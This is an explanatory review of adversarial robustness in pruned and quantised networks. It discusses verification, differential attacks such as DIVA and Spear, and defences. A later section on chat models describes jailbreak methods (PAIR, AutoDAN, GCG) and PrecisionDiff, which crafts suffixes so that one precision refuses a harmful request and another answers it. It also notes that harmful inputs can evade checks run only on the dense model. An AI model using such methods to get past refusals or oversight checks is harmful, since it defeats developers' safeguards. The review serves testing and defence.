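In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to explain why robustness often improves with moderate pruning but falls with heavier pruning. They start from Guo and colleagues' earlier result that an upper bound on the average Lipschitz constant falls as more weights are removed at random. They argue that very heavy pruning raises the condition number κ, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. If pruning empties a whole row or column of a square matrix, the smallest singular value is zero and κ is infinite.

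A high condition number κ can be harmful even if the largest singular value is modest. Suppose a layer has singular values 1 (the strong direction) and 0.1 (the weak direction), so κ is 10. If the useful part of an input has length 1 and lies in the weak direction, the layer shrinks it to 0.1. An attacker's change of length 0.1 in the strong direction keeps its length, so it ends up as large as the useful part. But a high κ can be harmless, for example when the weak direction carries nothing the network needs.

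Feng and colleagues' theorem does not establish that pruning raises κ. It states that κ is at least L/(2‖W‖), and they argue that κ must therefore rise as pruning shrinks ‖W‖. But their derivation treats the network as a single linear map, for which L can never exceed 2‖W‖. The lower bound is therefore never greater than 1, and κ is at least 1 for every matrix, pruned or not.

Their experiments show that their training method works, but not necessarily because it improves each layer's condition number, κ, which is the reason they give. They add a penalty on the Frobenius norm of each layer's weights. On a large CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.9% to 54.1% at 90% sparsity and from 45.6% to 53.5% at 95%. Halving every weight in a layer would lower the penalty and leave κ unchanged, so the gain could come from smaller weights.

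Feng and colleagues also report that pruning 90% of the weights with their method raised accuracy under PGD from 68.7% to 72.8%, while the two methods they compared it with lowered accuracy. These scores are surprisingly high, since the same method and architecture scored 57.6% under PGD at 90% sparsity in their main results, after a different form of adversarial training. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake follow the theory more closely in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, where they use a penalty that controls the condition number itself.

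### Why a proof may not survive rounding

Formal verification can show that a network has no adversarial examples within a given distance of an image. The verifier writes the network as a set of equations and adds the condition that some input within that distance is misclassified. A solver then checks whether any input satisfies all of these constraints. If none does, the network is robust at that image for that distance. Otherwise, the solver returns an adversarial example.

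Most verifiers treat the network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, so their proofs may not hold for the network as it actually runs, even if it is dense. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes work by Jia and Rinard, who found adversarial examples for a network running in floating-point arithmetic although its real-valued version had been proved robust. Quantisation introduces much larger rounding errors, so the quantised network computes a noticeably different function.

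Using more bits can change a decision that fewer bits preserved. For example, a network that outputs "yes" for values above 0.3 outputs "yes" for 0.3125. With a rounding step of 0.5, the value becomes 0.5 and the output is still "yes". With a step of 0.25, it becomes 0.25 and the output changes to "no". With a step of 0.125, it becomes 0.375 (rounding ties upwards) and the output is "yes" again.

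In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) built a tiny network that was robust for one input with one or three bits after the binary point, but not with two. For another input, only the version with two bits was robust. A robustness proof for a version with more or fewer bits therefore does not cover the version a developer uses.

To check how often this matters in practice, they then trained a small digit classifier, quantised it, and used a solver that follows the exact integer arithmetic. The perturbation budget was only one or two brightness levels out of 255. The table covers the 244 images on which every check finished.

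| Bits | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Only the real-valued network robust | Only the quantised network robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At 6 bits, a proof about the real-valued network would not have held for the quantised one on a quarter of the images. Most of these failures would probably have occurred without an attack, since the 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the unaltered images. Only 3.7% of the images were classified correctly but vulnerable to attack. At 8 bits that share was 3.3%, the same as for the real-valued network. Quantisation mostly reduced accuracy on unaltered images and changed which images were vulnerable. Some images were safe at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

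The exact checks also found adversarial examples that a repeated version of FGSM missed. The attack missed them on 1.6% of the images at 7 bits, which is only four images, and on none at 10 bits.

*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports similar reversals on two other small datasets, where some properties switched repeatedly between true and false as the number of bits changed. It attributes the switching to those properties already being close to failing, so any small change in the network could make them true or false.

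### How hard exact verification is

Exact checks are slow. Giacobbe and colleagues needed a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits, for a network with 890 neurons including its inputs. They achieved even these times only by rearranging the network's long sums so that the solver could handle them. For a network with 2,238 neurons, every check at 7 bits or more exceeded the 16-hour limit.

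Rounding makes verification harder partly because it changes the shape of the functions. The graph of a ReLU has just two straight pieces, and fast verifiers take advantage of this. Rounding turns the graph into a staircase, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible steps.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks can be PSPACE-hard, while the usual problem for real-valued networks is NP-complete. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) extends this kind of result to networks that process graphs, such as maps of who knows whom.

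Henzinger and colleagues' proof has limited relevance to ordinary robustness checks because it allows conditions on individual bits of the output and uses numbers with 2ᵏ bits, where k grows with the problem. If k is 30, each number has over a billion bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that the problem stays in NP for ordinary linear conditions, such as requiring the correct class to have the highest score.

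Better methods have also sped up the checks. Henzinger and colleagues made them up to a thousand times faster by computing some values in advance, using only as many bits as each variable needs, and removing duplicate calculations. *QVIP* (2022) instead turns the problem into an integer linear program, much as Khalil and colleagues did to attack binary networks.

### When a guarantee does carry over

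A developer can sometimes avoid a new robustness proof by showing that rounding changes the scores too little to alter the prediction. For example, if a linear classifier has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, and quantisation rounds its weights to the nearest multiple of 0.02 without clipping any, each weight moves by at most 0.01. Each class score then moves by at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the correct class's lead over any rival shrinks by at most 2. If a verifier has proved that the correct class leads by more than 2 for every input within the attacker's budget, and the altered inputs stay between 0 and 1, the quantised classifier is robust there too. A proof only that the correct class stays ahead would not be enough.

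The required gap grows quickly as the number of bits falls. Eight bits with a step of 0.02 cover a range of about 5. Covering the same range with 4 bits requires a step of 0.32, so the gap would have to exceed 32.

This calculation is very cautious because it assumes that every input is 1 and that every rounding error does as much harm as possible. If the errors were independent and evenly spread, the gap would typically change by only about 0.08 at the 8-bit step, even with every input at 1. This helps explain why 8-bit networks usually behave like the dense model even when no proof covers them, but an estimate of the typical change can't guarantee robustness against an attacker who chooses the input.

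The same method works for pruning. If a developer deletes 30 weights of size at most 0.02 from each class of this classifier, each score moves by at most 0.6. The gap between two scores then shrinks by at most 1.2, so a guaranteed gap above 1.2 stays positive. Fine-tuning afterwards changes the other weights too, so the developer must add those changes to the total. In a deep network, later layers can enlarge errors from earlier ones, so networks with small Lipschitz constants are easier to compress without losing a guarantee.

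## Can an input fool the compressed model and leave the dense one unaffected?

For most images, an attacker can find a change that fools the compressed model but not the dense one, at least if neither has had adversarial training. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, made small changes to ImageNet photographs so that 8-bit networks misclassified 92% to 97% of them while the dense originals still classified them correctly. A developer who investigated one of these failures by running the image through the dense model would find nothing wrong. An ordinary attack aimed directly at the same 8-bit networks fooled them on more than 98% of the images, so the result doesn't mean that quantisation made them easier to fool.

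### Disagreement without an attack

Two models can have almost the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. Hao and colleagues quantised three ImageNet classifiers to 8 bits with quantisation-aware training and compared each one with its dense original on 30,000 photographs. The quantised networks kept at least 96% of the original accuracy.

| Network | Dense accuracy | 8-bit accuracy | Images only the dense model got right | Images only the 8-bit model got right | Disagreement |
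|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

Quantising ResNet-50 created 1,510 new errors and corrected 925 old ones. The change in accuracy looks small because it reflects only the net increase of 585 errors. The two models disagreed on more than 2,435 images, since that total leaves out images they both got wrong in different ways. Pruned networks, compressed to a third of their size, disagreed with the dense ones on 17% to 34% of images.

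Disagreement is much rarer on easier tasks. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that a ResNet-20 and its 8-bit copy gave different answers on 62 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Two handwritten-digit classifiers disagreed with their compressed copies on fewer than 10 images out of 10,000. These numbers cover only images in the test set. An attacker can start from an image on which the models agree and look for a change that makes them disagree.

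### Searching for disagreements

Programmers have long used differential testing, in which they give the same input to two programs that should behave identically and compare the outputs. They don't need to know the right answer in advance, because if the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to neural networks, using gradients to find realistic changes to an image, such as brightening or rotating it, that made different networks disagree.

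*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to compressed models. The decision boundaries of a dense model and its compressed copy nearly coincide, so their predictions differ only for inputs that fall between the two boundaries. DiffChaser therefore looks for images on which a model's top two class scores are nearly equal. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of an image, selects those with the closest top two scores, mixes their pixels, adds random changes and repeats until the two models give different answers. It needs only the models' output scores, not their weights or gradients.

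Xie and colleagues reduced some of a model's weights from 32 bits to 16, then gave DiffChaser two minutes per image to find an input on which the original and reduced-precision models disagreed. It succeeded for all 100 starting images when at least half of the weights were reduced, and for 82% to 95% of them when only 1% were. DeepXplore never succeeded for more than 21%.

DiffChaser also tested models converted for use on phones without quantisation. It still found disagreements for 4% to 18% of images with TensorFlow Lite, a converter for Android, and for 85% to 100% with CoreML, the equivalent for Apple devices. The paper suggests that differences in software and floating-point arithmetic may be the cause. To attribute a disagreement to compression, a tester should therefore run both models on the same software and hardware.

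Tian and colleagues made the search much faster with a tool called DFLARE. It repeatedly changes a single image by adding noise, blurring it or altering random pixels. It keeps a change if it widens the gap between the two models' confidence or produces a combination of outputs that is new to the search. DFLARE was tested on 21 pairs of original and compressed models, with the compressed ones made by pruning, quantisation or training a smaller network to copy the original. It turned every starting image into one that the two models classified differently, using about 25 queries on average, compared with more than 3,600 for DiffChaser.

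DFLARE is a testing tool, and its success rate is not comparable to that of an attack, because its search has no perturbation budget and counts any disagreement, including cases where the compressed model is right and the dense one wrong. But the number of queries it needs can still help a developer choose between compressed models with nearly the same accuracy. Tian and colleagues made thirteen copies of a VGG-16, pruning a different layer in each. All thirteen had accuracy within 0.1 points of the original, yet DFLARE needed many more queries to find a disagreement when the pruned layer was the last one than when it was the first.

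### The DIVA attack

Hao and colleagues turned differential testing into an attack called DIVA. It searches for a change δ, within the usual budget, that solves:

maximise over permitted δ: p_dense(x + δ) − c · p_compressed(x + δ)

Each p is the probability that a model assigns to the true label. Increasing the first term keeps the dense model correct, and reducing p_compressed makes the compressed model fail. The constant c balances the two aims. Hao and colleagues normally used c = 1 and ran the search with PGD.

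An input can fool a compressed model without changing the dense model's answer. In a small example, the dense model computes x₁ + 0.3x₂ and answers "yes" if the result is positive. Pruning removes the smaller weight, so the compressed model computes only x₁. Both models correctly answer "yes" for the input (0.1, 1), and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.2. Lowering x₁ by 0.2 changes the pruned model's answer to "no". The dense model's score also falls, from 0.4 to 0.2, but it stays positive, so the answer is still "yes". The attacker can offset part of that drop by raising x₂, which has no effect on the pruned model.

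| Input | Dense score | Pruned score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Differential attack, budget 0.2: (−0.1, 1.2) | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| Direct attack on the pruned model, budget 0.5: (−0.4, 1) | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Differential attack, budget 0.5: (−0.4, 1.5) | 0.05 | −0.40 |

An attacker with a budget of 0.2 cannot fool the dense model, because its score never falls below 0.14. Pruning has made the network less robust at this input, and a direct attack on the pruned model would show this just as well.

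With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can fool either model. The direct attack on the pruned model lowers x₁ as far as possible and leaves x₂ unchanged, which also fools the dense model. The differential attack raises x₂ as well, to keep the dense model correct. The dense model is still not robust, because the attacker could have fooled it with the same budget.

The example also shows why DIVA compares probabilities rather than raw scores. With raw scores and c = 1, the objective would be (x₁ + 0.3x₂) − x₁ = 0.3x₂, which doesn't depend on x₁, so the attack would never flip the pruned model. But a probability changes fastest with the score when it is near 50%. With the usual logistic function, the pruned model starts at 52% and the dense one at 60%. Lowering x₁ therefore reduces the pruned model's probability slightly more than the dense model's, so the attack lowers x₁, as it must to flip the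 pruned model.

### How much the attacker has to know

Hao and colleagues tested DIVA on 3,000 ImageNet photographs that all the relevant models had classified correctly, so existing disagreements between models could not inflate the results. An attack succeeded only if the compressed model became wrong and the dense one stayed right. Each pixel could change by at most 8/255. For comparison, they ran ordinary PGD directly on the 8-bit models and counted successes in the same way.

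| Attack | Models the attacker has | Success against 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| DIVA | Dense and compressed | 92.3% to 97% |
| DIVA | Compressed only | 71.1% to 96.2% |
| DIVA | Neither | 30.3% to 77.2% |
| PGD | Compressed only | 30.2% to 50.9% |

In one successful attack, the dense ResNet-50 still classified a pineapple correctly with 76% confidence, while the 8-bit copy classified it as a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79% confidence.

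Most realistically, the attacker probably has only the compressed model, since the dense original may never leave the company's servers. The attacker then trains a full-precision network to copy the compressed model's outputs, and runs DIVA on the compressed model and this dense stand-in. An attacker with neither model has to build stand-ins for both.

These results may somewhat overstate how well the attacks would work in practice. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned the dense networks from public ImageNet weights and, where they could, started the stand-ins from public ImageNet weights too, so the stand-ins were probably quite similar to their targets from the start. A company's privately trained network might be harder to imitate. The attack that had access to neither model was also weaker on a stricter measure, which counted a success only if the compressed model's answer was outside the dense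 model's top five. It succeeded on 18% to 21% of images, fewer than PGD.

On pruned networks, including some that were also quantised, DIVA with full access succeeded on 98% to 100% of images. PGD came much closer to DIVA on these networks than on the quantised ones. Hao and colleagues suggest that pruning had already made the compressed and dense models so different that an attack on one often failed to fool the other.

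They also attacked a face-recognition network that had 99.4% accuracy when dense and 99.0% at 8 bits. They ran the 8-bit version on the kind of processor found in phones, using software that does not provide gradients, so they took the gradients from a simulation of the quantised network. The attack still succeeded on 98% of images when moved from the simulation to real 8-bit arithmetic.

### The Spear attack

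DIVA runs a new search for every image. Spear, the attack by Yu and colleagues, instead trains a network, the attacker, that takes an image and adds a small change to it. A second network, the detector, learns to tell altered images from clean ones, which pushes the attacker towards changes that are hard to notice. The weights of the dense and compressed models stay fixed throughout. Training minimises this loss:

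L = α₁ · P(clean) + α₂ / P(attacked) + β₁ · D(clean) + β₂ / D(attacked) + γ · A

P, the prediction loss, measures how much the two models' chosen classes differ. D, the distillation loss, compares the probabilities they give to all the classes. Both should be small on clean images and large on attacked ones, so their values on attacked images appear as reciprocals. A is the detector's loss, and the Greek letters weight the terms.

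Yu and colleagues describe their aim as making the compressed model fail while the dense one behaves normally, but minimizing the loss they print only makes the two models' predictions differ. For an image of a cat, the intended result is that the compressed model predicts "dog" and the dense one predicts "cat". The loss could be just as low if these predictions were swapped, or if the models gave two different wrong answers. It has no term like the first one in DIVA's objective, which compares the dense model's prediction on the attacked image with the true label.

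In the paper's chart for image classification, Spear had only a trivial effect on the dense models, a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer. This may well be true, but the loss printed in the paper does not explain it. Perhaps the compressed models were easier to push over a decision boundary, so the attacker learned to fool them and not the dense ones. The code might also include a term that the formula leaves out.

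Yu and colleagues also trained versions of Spear with one term missing. The table shows the accuracy of two compressed ResNet-50s on ImageNet under attack, at the largest budget they tried. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Version of Spear | 90% pruned | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Without P(clean) | 22.5% | 22.1% |
| Without D(clean) | 23.0% | 23.4% |
| Without P(attacked) | 30.8% | 25.3% |
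| Without D(attacked) | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| Without the detector loss | 26.6% | 25.9% |

They conclude that every term helps, but this can't be right for the two clean-image terms as printed. The attacker network cannot affect how two fixed models respond to unaltered images, so these terms are constants in the loss, and removing them does not change the training. The apparent benefit of 2 to 3 points must come from chance differences between training runs or from code that differs from the printed loss. The terms for attacked images made a difference of 5 to 11 points, which is more convincing.

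### Were Spear's comparisons fair?

Yu and colleagues also tested Spear on object detection, where a network draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and names them. The scores below are average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 100, for the detector Mask R-CNN at a budget of 0.1.

| Attack | Dense | 90% pruned | 2:4 sparse | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 41.4 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
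| DeepFool | 38.9 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| PGD | 35.1 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Spear | Not reported | 32.3 | 32.0 | 33.1 |

Spear lowered the compressed detectors' scores by 2 to 3 points more than PGD did. But there is no result for Spear on the dense detector, so we can't tell whether it was a differential attack here. It may have damaged the dense detector just as much.

The other attacks also look suspiciously weak. FGSM did only half a point more damage to the dense detector when the budget was raised a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1. Yu and colleagues do not state the scale of the pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the budget at which Hao and colleagues' PGD fooled 8-bit classifiers on over 98% of images. Object detection is a different task, but a working PGD attack with that budget should probably have done far more damage.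 If pixels run from 0 to 255, the budget is less than one brightness level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store.

Yu and colleagues also do not state whether they computed the comparison attacks directly on each compressed model or reused inputs made for the dense one. If they reused inputs, only Spear had access to the compressed model, and its lead of 2 to 3 points would be weak evidence that a differential loss helps.

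### An attack that damages both models

Huckelberry and colleagues' 2026 attack through a stand-in network reduced the accuracy of full-precision models about as much as that of 8-bit ones, although their paper describes the attack as specific to quantised hardware. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 47.3 points for the 8-bit classifier and 44.6 points for the full-precision version. On a second task, deciding whether a photograph contains a person, the 8-bit model lost 10.4 points and the full-precision model lost 12.1.

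The paper's claim rests on a comparison with attacks that query the model for confidence scores. Its attack beat these on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model but not on the full-precision one, where one version of Square Attack lowered accuracy by 82.2 points. This is evidence that some query attacks work badly on quantised networks, probably because of gradient masking, but not that the quantised network has a weakness the full-precision one lacks.

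Even a large difference in average accuracy doesn't show how many images fooled only the compressed model. If the dense model stays correct on 70 of 100 attacked images and the compressed model on 40, that number could be anything from 30 to 60. To find it, a tester has to check both models on each image. Hao and colleagues did this, and *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) does it for vision-language models that divide an image into pieces and discard some of them.

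### What a differential attack adds to a direct one

A differential attack usually won't lower a compressed model's measured robust accuracy more than a standard attack does, because it must also keep the dense model correct. When Hao and colleagues counted all failures of the 8-bit model, regardless of the dense model's output, PGD succeeded on 98.4% to 98.7% of images and DIVA, the differential attack, on 95.1% to 97.0%. Keeping the dense model correct therefore reduced the success rate by only 1.7 to 3.6 points, but PGD was still the better test of the 8-bit model's robustness alone.

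The one small exception was a quantised network that had received adversarial training, on which DIVA left 21.8% robust accuracy and PGD left 22.6%. DIVA uses a different objective from PGD, so it probably found a few adversarial examples that PGD missed. A better direct attack could have found them too.

DIVA adds a way to evade checks made on the dense model. Hao and colleagues cite Facebook's estimate that its networks ran on more than 2,000 kinds of chip. Such a company may have thousands of compressed versions of one network and investigate problems using only the dense original. If customers report that a camera keeps misreading certain images, the engineers may run those images through the dense model, see correct answers and look for the fault elsewhere. The same could happen with a language model if its developer checks harmful prompts only on the full-precision version.

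An ordinary direct attack can also evade this kind of check. PGD is not designed to keep the dense model correct, but the dense model was still correct on 30% to 51% of the images while the 8-bit model failed. DIVA produces this mismatch much more often.

DIVA's success rate is a poor measure of how much robustness compression removes. Most of the dense networks in these tests had no adversarial training, so an attacker could probably have fooled them directly on nearly all the same images, as in the toy example with a budget of 0.5. To show that compression removed robustness, a tester needs images on which a strong direct attack fails against the dense model but succeeds against the compressed one. Using exact checks, Giacobbe and colleagues found that only 2.9% of images at 8 bits either met this condition or were misclassified because of quantisation alone, but their network and budget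 were far smaller than Hao and colleagues'.

### Defences

The most direct defence is to run suspicious images on the exact compressed model that failed, so that an attack can't go undetected just because the dense model is unaffected. This is hard in practice for a developer with thousands of versions, who has to know which one each device was running and be able to reproduce it.

A developer could instead run both models on every image and flag any disagreement. This would catch every successful differential attack, but it would also flag at least 8.1% of ordinary photographs for a network like Hao and colleagues' ResNet-50. Running both models would also give up most of the savings from compression, unless the developer checked only a sample of images. An attacker who knew about the check could try to make both models give the same wrong answer.

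Another approach is to bring the two models closer before release. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models*, search for disagreements with an objective much like DIVA's, then fine-tune the compressed model to give the dense model's answers on the images they find. They tested one pruned ResNet-18 with exactly the same accuracy as its dense original, 95.80%. Among 50,000 altered images, they still found 1,959 that changed the pruned model's answer but not the dense one's. Fine-tuning corrected almost all the disagreements the search had found. They had to mix in the original training data, because fine-tuning on the disagreements alone greatly reduced accuracy.

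Correcting known examples is easier than resisting a new attack, so the more important test is to repeat the search on the repaired model. Tian and colleagues did this for a different repair, useful when the developer can't retrain the compressed model. They added a small network that predicts the dense model's answer from the compressed model's class probabilities. It corrected up to 48% of the disagreements and made DFLARE less effective on the repaired models. Both repairs make the compressed model imitate the dense one, so they can't be expected to make it much more robust than the dense model.

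Adversarial training makes it harder to fool only the compressed model. When Hao and colleagues quantised an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the share of images on which only the compressed model failed dropped to 10.5% under PGD and 12.8% under DIVA with c = 5. They think such training brings the two models' decision boundaries closer together. However, they report that DIVA worked best with c = 1.5, where its success rate was "10.1% higher" than PGD's. If they mean percentage points, DIVA still succeeded on about 21% of images, twice as many as PGD. A developer who tested only one value of c could therefore have greatly underestimated the remaining risk.

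## Do language models still refuse harmful requests after quantisation?

Language models quantised to 8 bits mostly refuse harmful requests about as often as before. At 4 bits, the results vary widely. Some models hardly change, but the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model, fell by more than 60 percentage points even though its text quality score rose. Some of the variation comes from the models and quantisation methods, and some from how researchers decide what counts as a refusal.

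Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and quantisation could undo some of that training. To check, testers send harmful requests and measure the share that the model answers, often called the attack success rate. Unlike in robustness tests for image classifiers, the attacker isn't limited to small changes to the input, and can ask plainly, rewrite the whole request or add any amount of text. A prompt that gets around the refusals is called a jailbreak. The replies also have no true labels to compare them with, so testers rely on people, a list of refusal phrases or another language model to judge whether the model complied.

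### Plain requests

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three chat models with five quantisation methods. GPTQ and AWQ store weights in 4 bits, while the other three methods, including FP8, use 8 bits for both weights and activations. The table shows the share of safe replies to harmful requests for two of the models.

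| Model and language | Full precision | FP8 | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3% | 82.3% | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | 14.6% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 30.4% | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | 81.0% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 79.2% | 77.6% | 72.3% |

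Testing only in English would have missed most of the damage. Al Hakim and colleagues counted nonsensical replies separately, so a drop in safe replies does not necessarily mean a rise in harmful ones. GPTQ also cut Llama's score on a multiple-choice safety test from 76.5% to 34.7%, so the quantised model may have been damaged more generally.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger losses in English. He compared refusals with text quality, measured by how closely a model's output matches reference text, for 51 combinations of model and precision. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 12 to 68 points less often, but none of their quality scores fell by as much as 2 points, and some rose. A developer who checked only quality would have approved these copies. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell 68 points with GPTQ and 62 with AWQ, while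 its quality score rose by about 8 points both times.

The number of bits does not explain these losses. Kadadekar also tested GGUF files, using a judge model to score refusals. Refusals changed by at most 2.7 points in the common 4-bit version, compared with up to 51.4 points for GPTQ. At about 2 bits, the largest change in the GGUF files was 16.4 points.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found that quantisation barely changed how often three models gave harmful replies. They sent 313 harmful requests to each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The share of harmful replies was the same at 16 and 4 bits for Qwen3-4B (4.8%) and Gemma-2-9B (2.2%), and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B.

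Earlier work was mixed too. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found that post-training quantisation can weaken refusals, and that larger models behaved more consistently across quantisation methods. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong and colleagues (2024) found quantisation generally safer than pruning. Their study covers trustworthiness broadly, including fairness, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals in pruned language models. There is little other work on that question.

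### Transferred and direct jailbreaks

Tests with plain requests don't show how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its refusals. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, report that the effect of quantisation on jailbreaks varied. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, the study found that heavy quantisation could make models more vulnerable, while moderate quantisation could make them less so. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) points out that Kumar and colleagues tried only one attack, and only on Llama models.

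*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) provides the most useful comparison because it separates transferred attacks from direct ones. It tests Vicuna 13B and copies quantised with AWQ and GPTQ, but doesn't state the number of bits. The attacks include PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's replies; AutoDAN, which evolves a readable prompt; and GCG, which uses gradients to choose text to add to the request. The table shows attack success rates as judged by people.

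| Attack | Original, direct | AWQ, direct | AWQ, transferred | GPTQ, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 48.2% |

Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that quantised models resist transferred attacks better but may be more vulnerable to direct ones. The AWQ copy was 20 to 23 points more vulnerable to direct attacks than to transferred ones. Testing it only with prompts reused from the original model would have made it look much safer than it was, as happens with image classifiers.

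But in the human judgements, all three direct attacks succeeded less often on the AWQ copy than on the original. The evidence that the copy was more vulnerable comes from two automatic judges, which scored PAIR higher on it, and from questions asked without any attack, where the success rate rose from 33.9% to 44.6%, a rise of only six questions out of 56. By the researchers' own scale, half of the questions are legal and ethical, including how to take a good photograph, so some of the extra answers may have been harmless.

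The choice of judge can reverse the result for transferred attacks. Human judges found that GCG prompts made for the original model succeeded 92.9% of the time on that model and 42.9% of the time on its AWQ-quantised copy. When a GPT model judged the same attacks and counted only full compliance as success, the rates were 41.1% and 62.5%, respectively.

### Which safety properties survived

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared several abilities and safeguards across the 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit AWQ and INT4 versions of Qwen3-4B. INT4 is a simpler 4-bit version that rounds weights to evenly spaced values. The first four rows below are multiple-choice scores. For the rest, the model wrote replies and another language model judged them.

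| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 71.6% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Truthfulness | 51.5% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| Avoiding social bias | 42.0% | 43.7% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 68.2% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 62.9% |
| Explicit instructions followed | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Ordinary user requests met | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
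| Deceptive requests carried out | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Harmful requests answered | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

Quantisation had no clear effect on refusal. The AWQ version answered slightly fewer harmful requests than the original and the INT4 version slightly more, but with 300 requests per test, differences of about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The model stayed truthful at every precision. The clearest failure was that the INT4 version carried out 11 percentage points more of the deceptive requests than the original, though it followed explicit instructions almost as well.

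Agnihotri and colleagues call this uneven pattern jagged robustness. They suggest that quantisation does more damage when a request is vague or morally grey, as many of the deceptive ones were, than when it is plainly harmful. This is plausible, but the tests differ in many other ways. The multiple-choice results alone did not convince the researchers that safety was changing differently from general ability.

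The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to do much worse, with the share of harmful requests answered rising from 56.7% at 16 bits to 77.6% at INT4. But a check for repeated phrases marked 42% of the INT4 version's replies as incoherent, up from 3%, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. The judge may have counted some garbled replies as compliance. The damage hardly showed on the multiple-choice tests, because there the model only ranks answers that the tester supplies.

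### Searching for requests that only one version refuses

Differential attacks such as DIVA and Spear, which look for images that fool only the compressed model, have an equivalent for text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, built a tool called PrecisionDiff that adds text s to a harmful request so that a model refuses at one precision and answers at another:

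minimise over s: L_target(agree) + λ · L_reference(refuse)

L_target(agree) measures how unlikely the model is to begin by agreeing at the precision under attack, and L_reference(refuse) measures how unlikely it is to refuse at the other precision. The search uses the gradients of both terms to suggest replacement tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps the ones that work best. It replaces whole tokens because text can't be adjusted smoothly like a pixel.

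Wang and colleagues used PrecisionDiff to run a separate search for each of 50 harmful requests on four models. On average, it found text that a model refused with 16-bit integers but answered with 8-bit integers for 99.5% of the requests. Between two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, the average was 84%.

The BF16 and FP16 result shows that these disagreements can occur without compression, since both formats take the same amount of memory. Wang and colleagues treat BF16 as the more precise, but FP16 stores three more bits of each number's fraction. With a shorter search, they also produced the reverse result, in which the BF16 version answered and the FP16 version refused, for 52% to 72% of requests. The search seems to bring a model so close to the boundary between refusing and answering that a tiny numerical difference determines which it does. These results do not show that the lower-precision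 version is easier to jailbreak overall.

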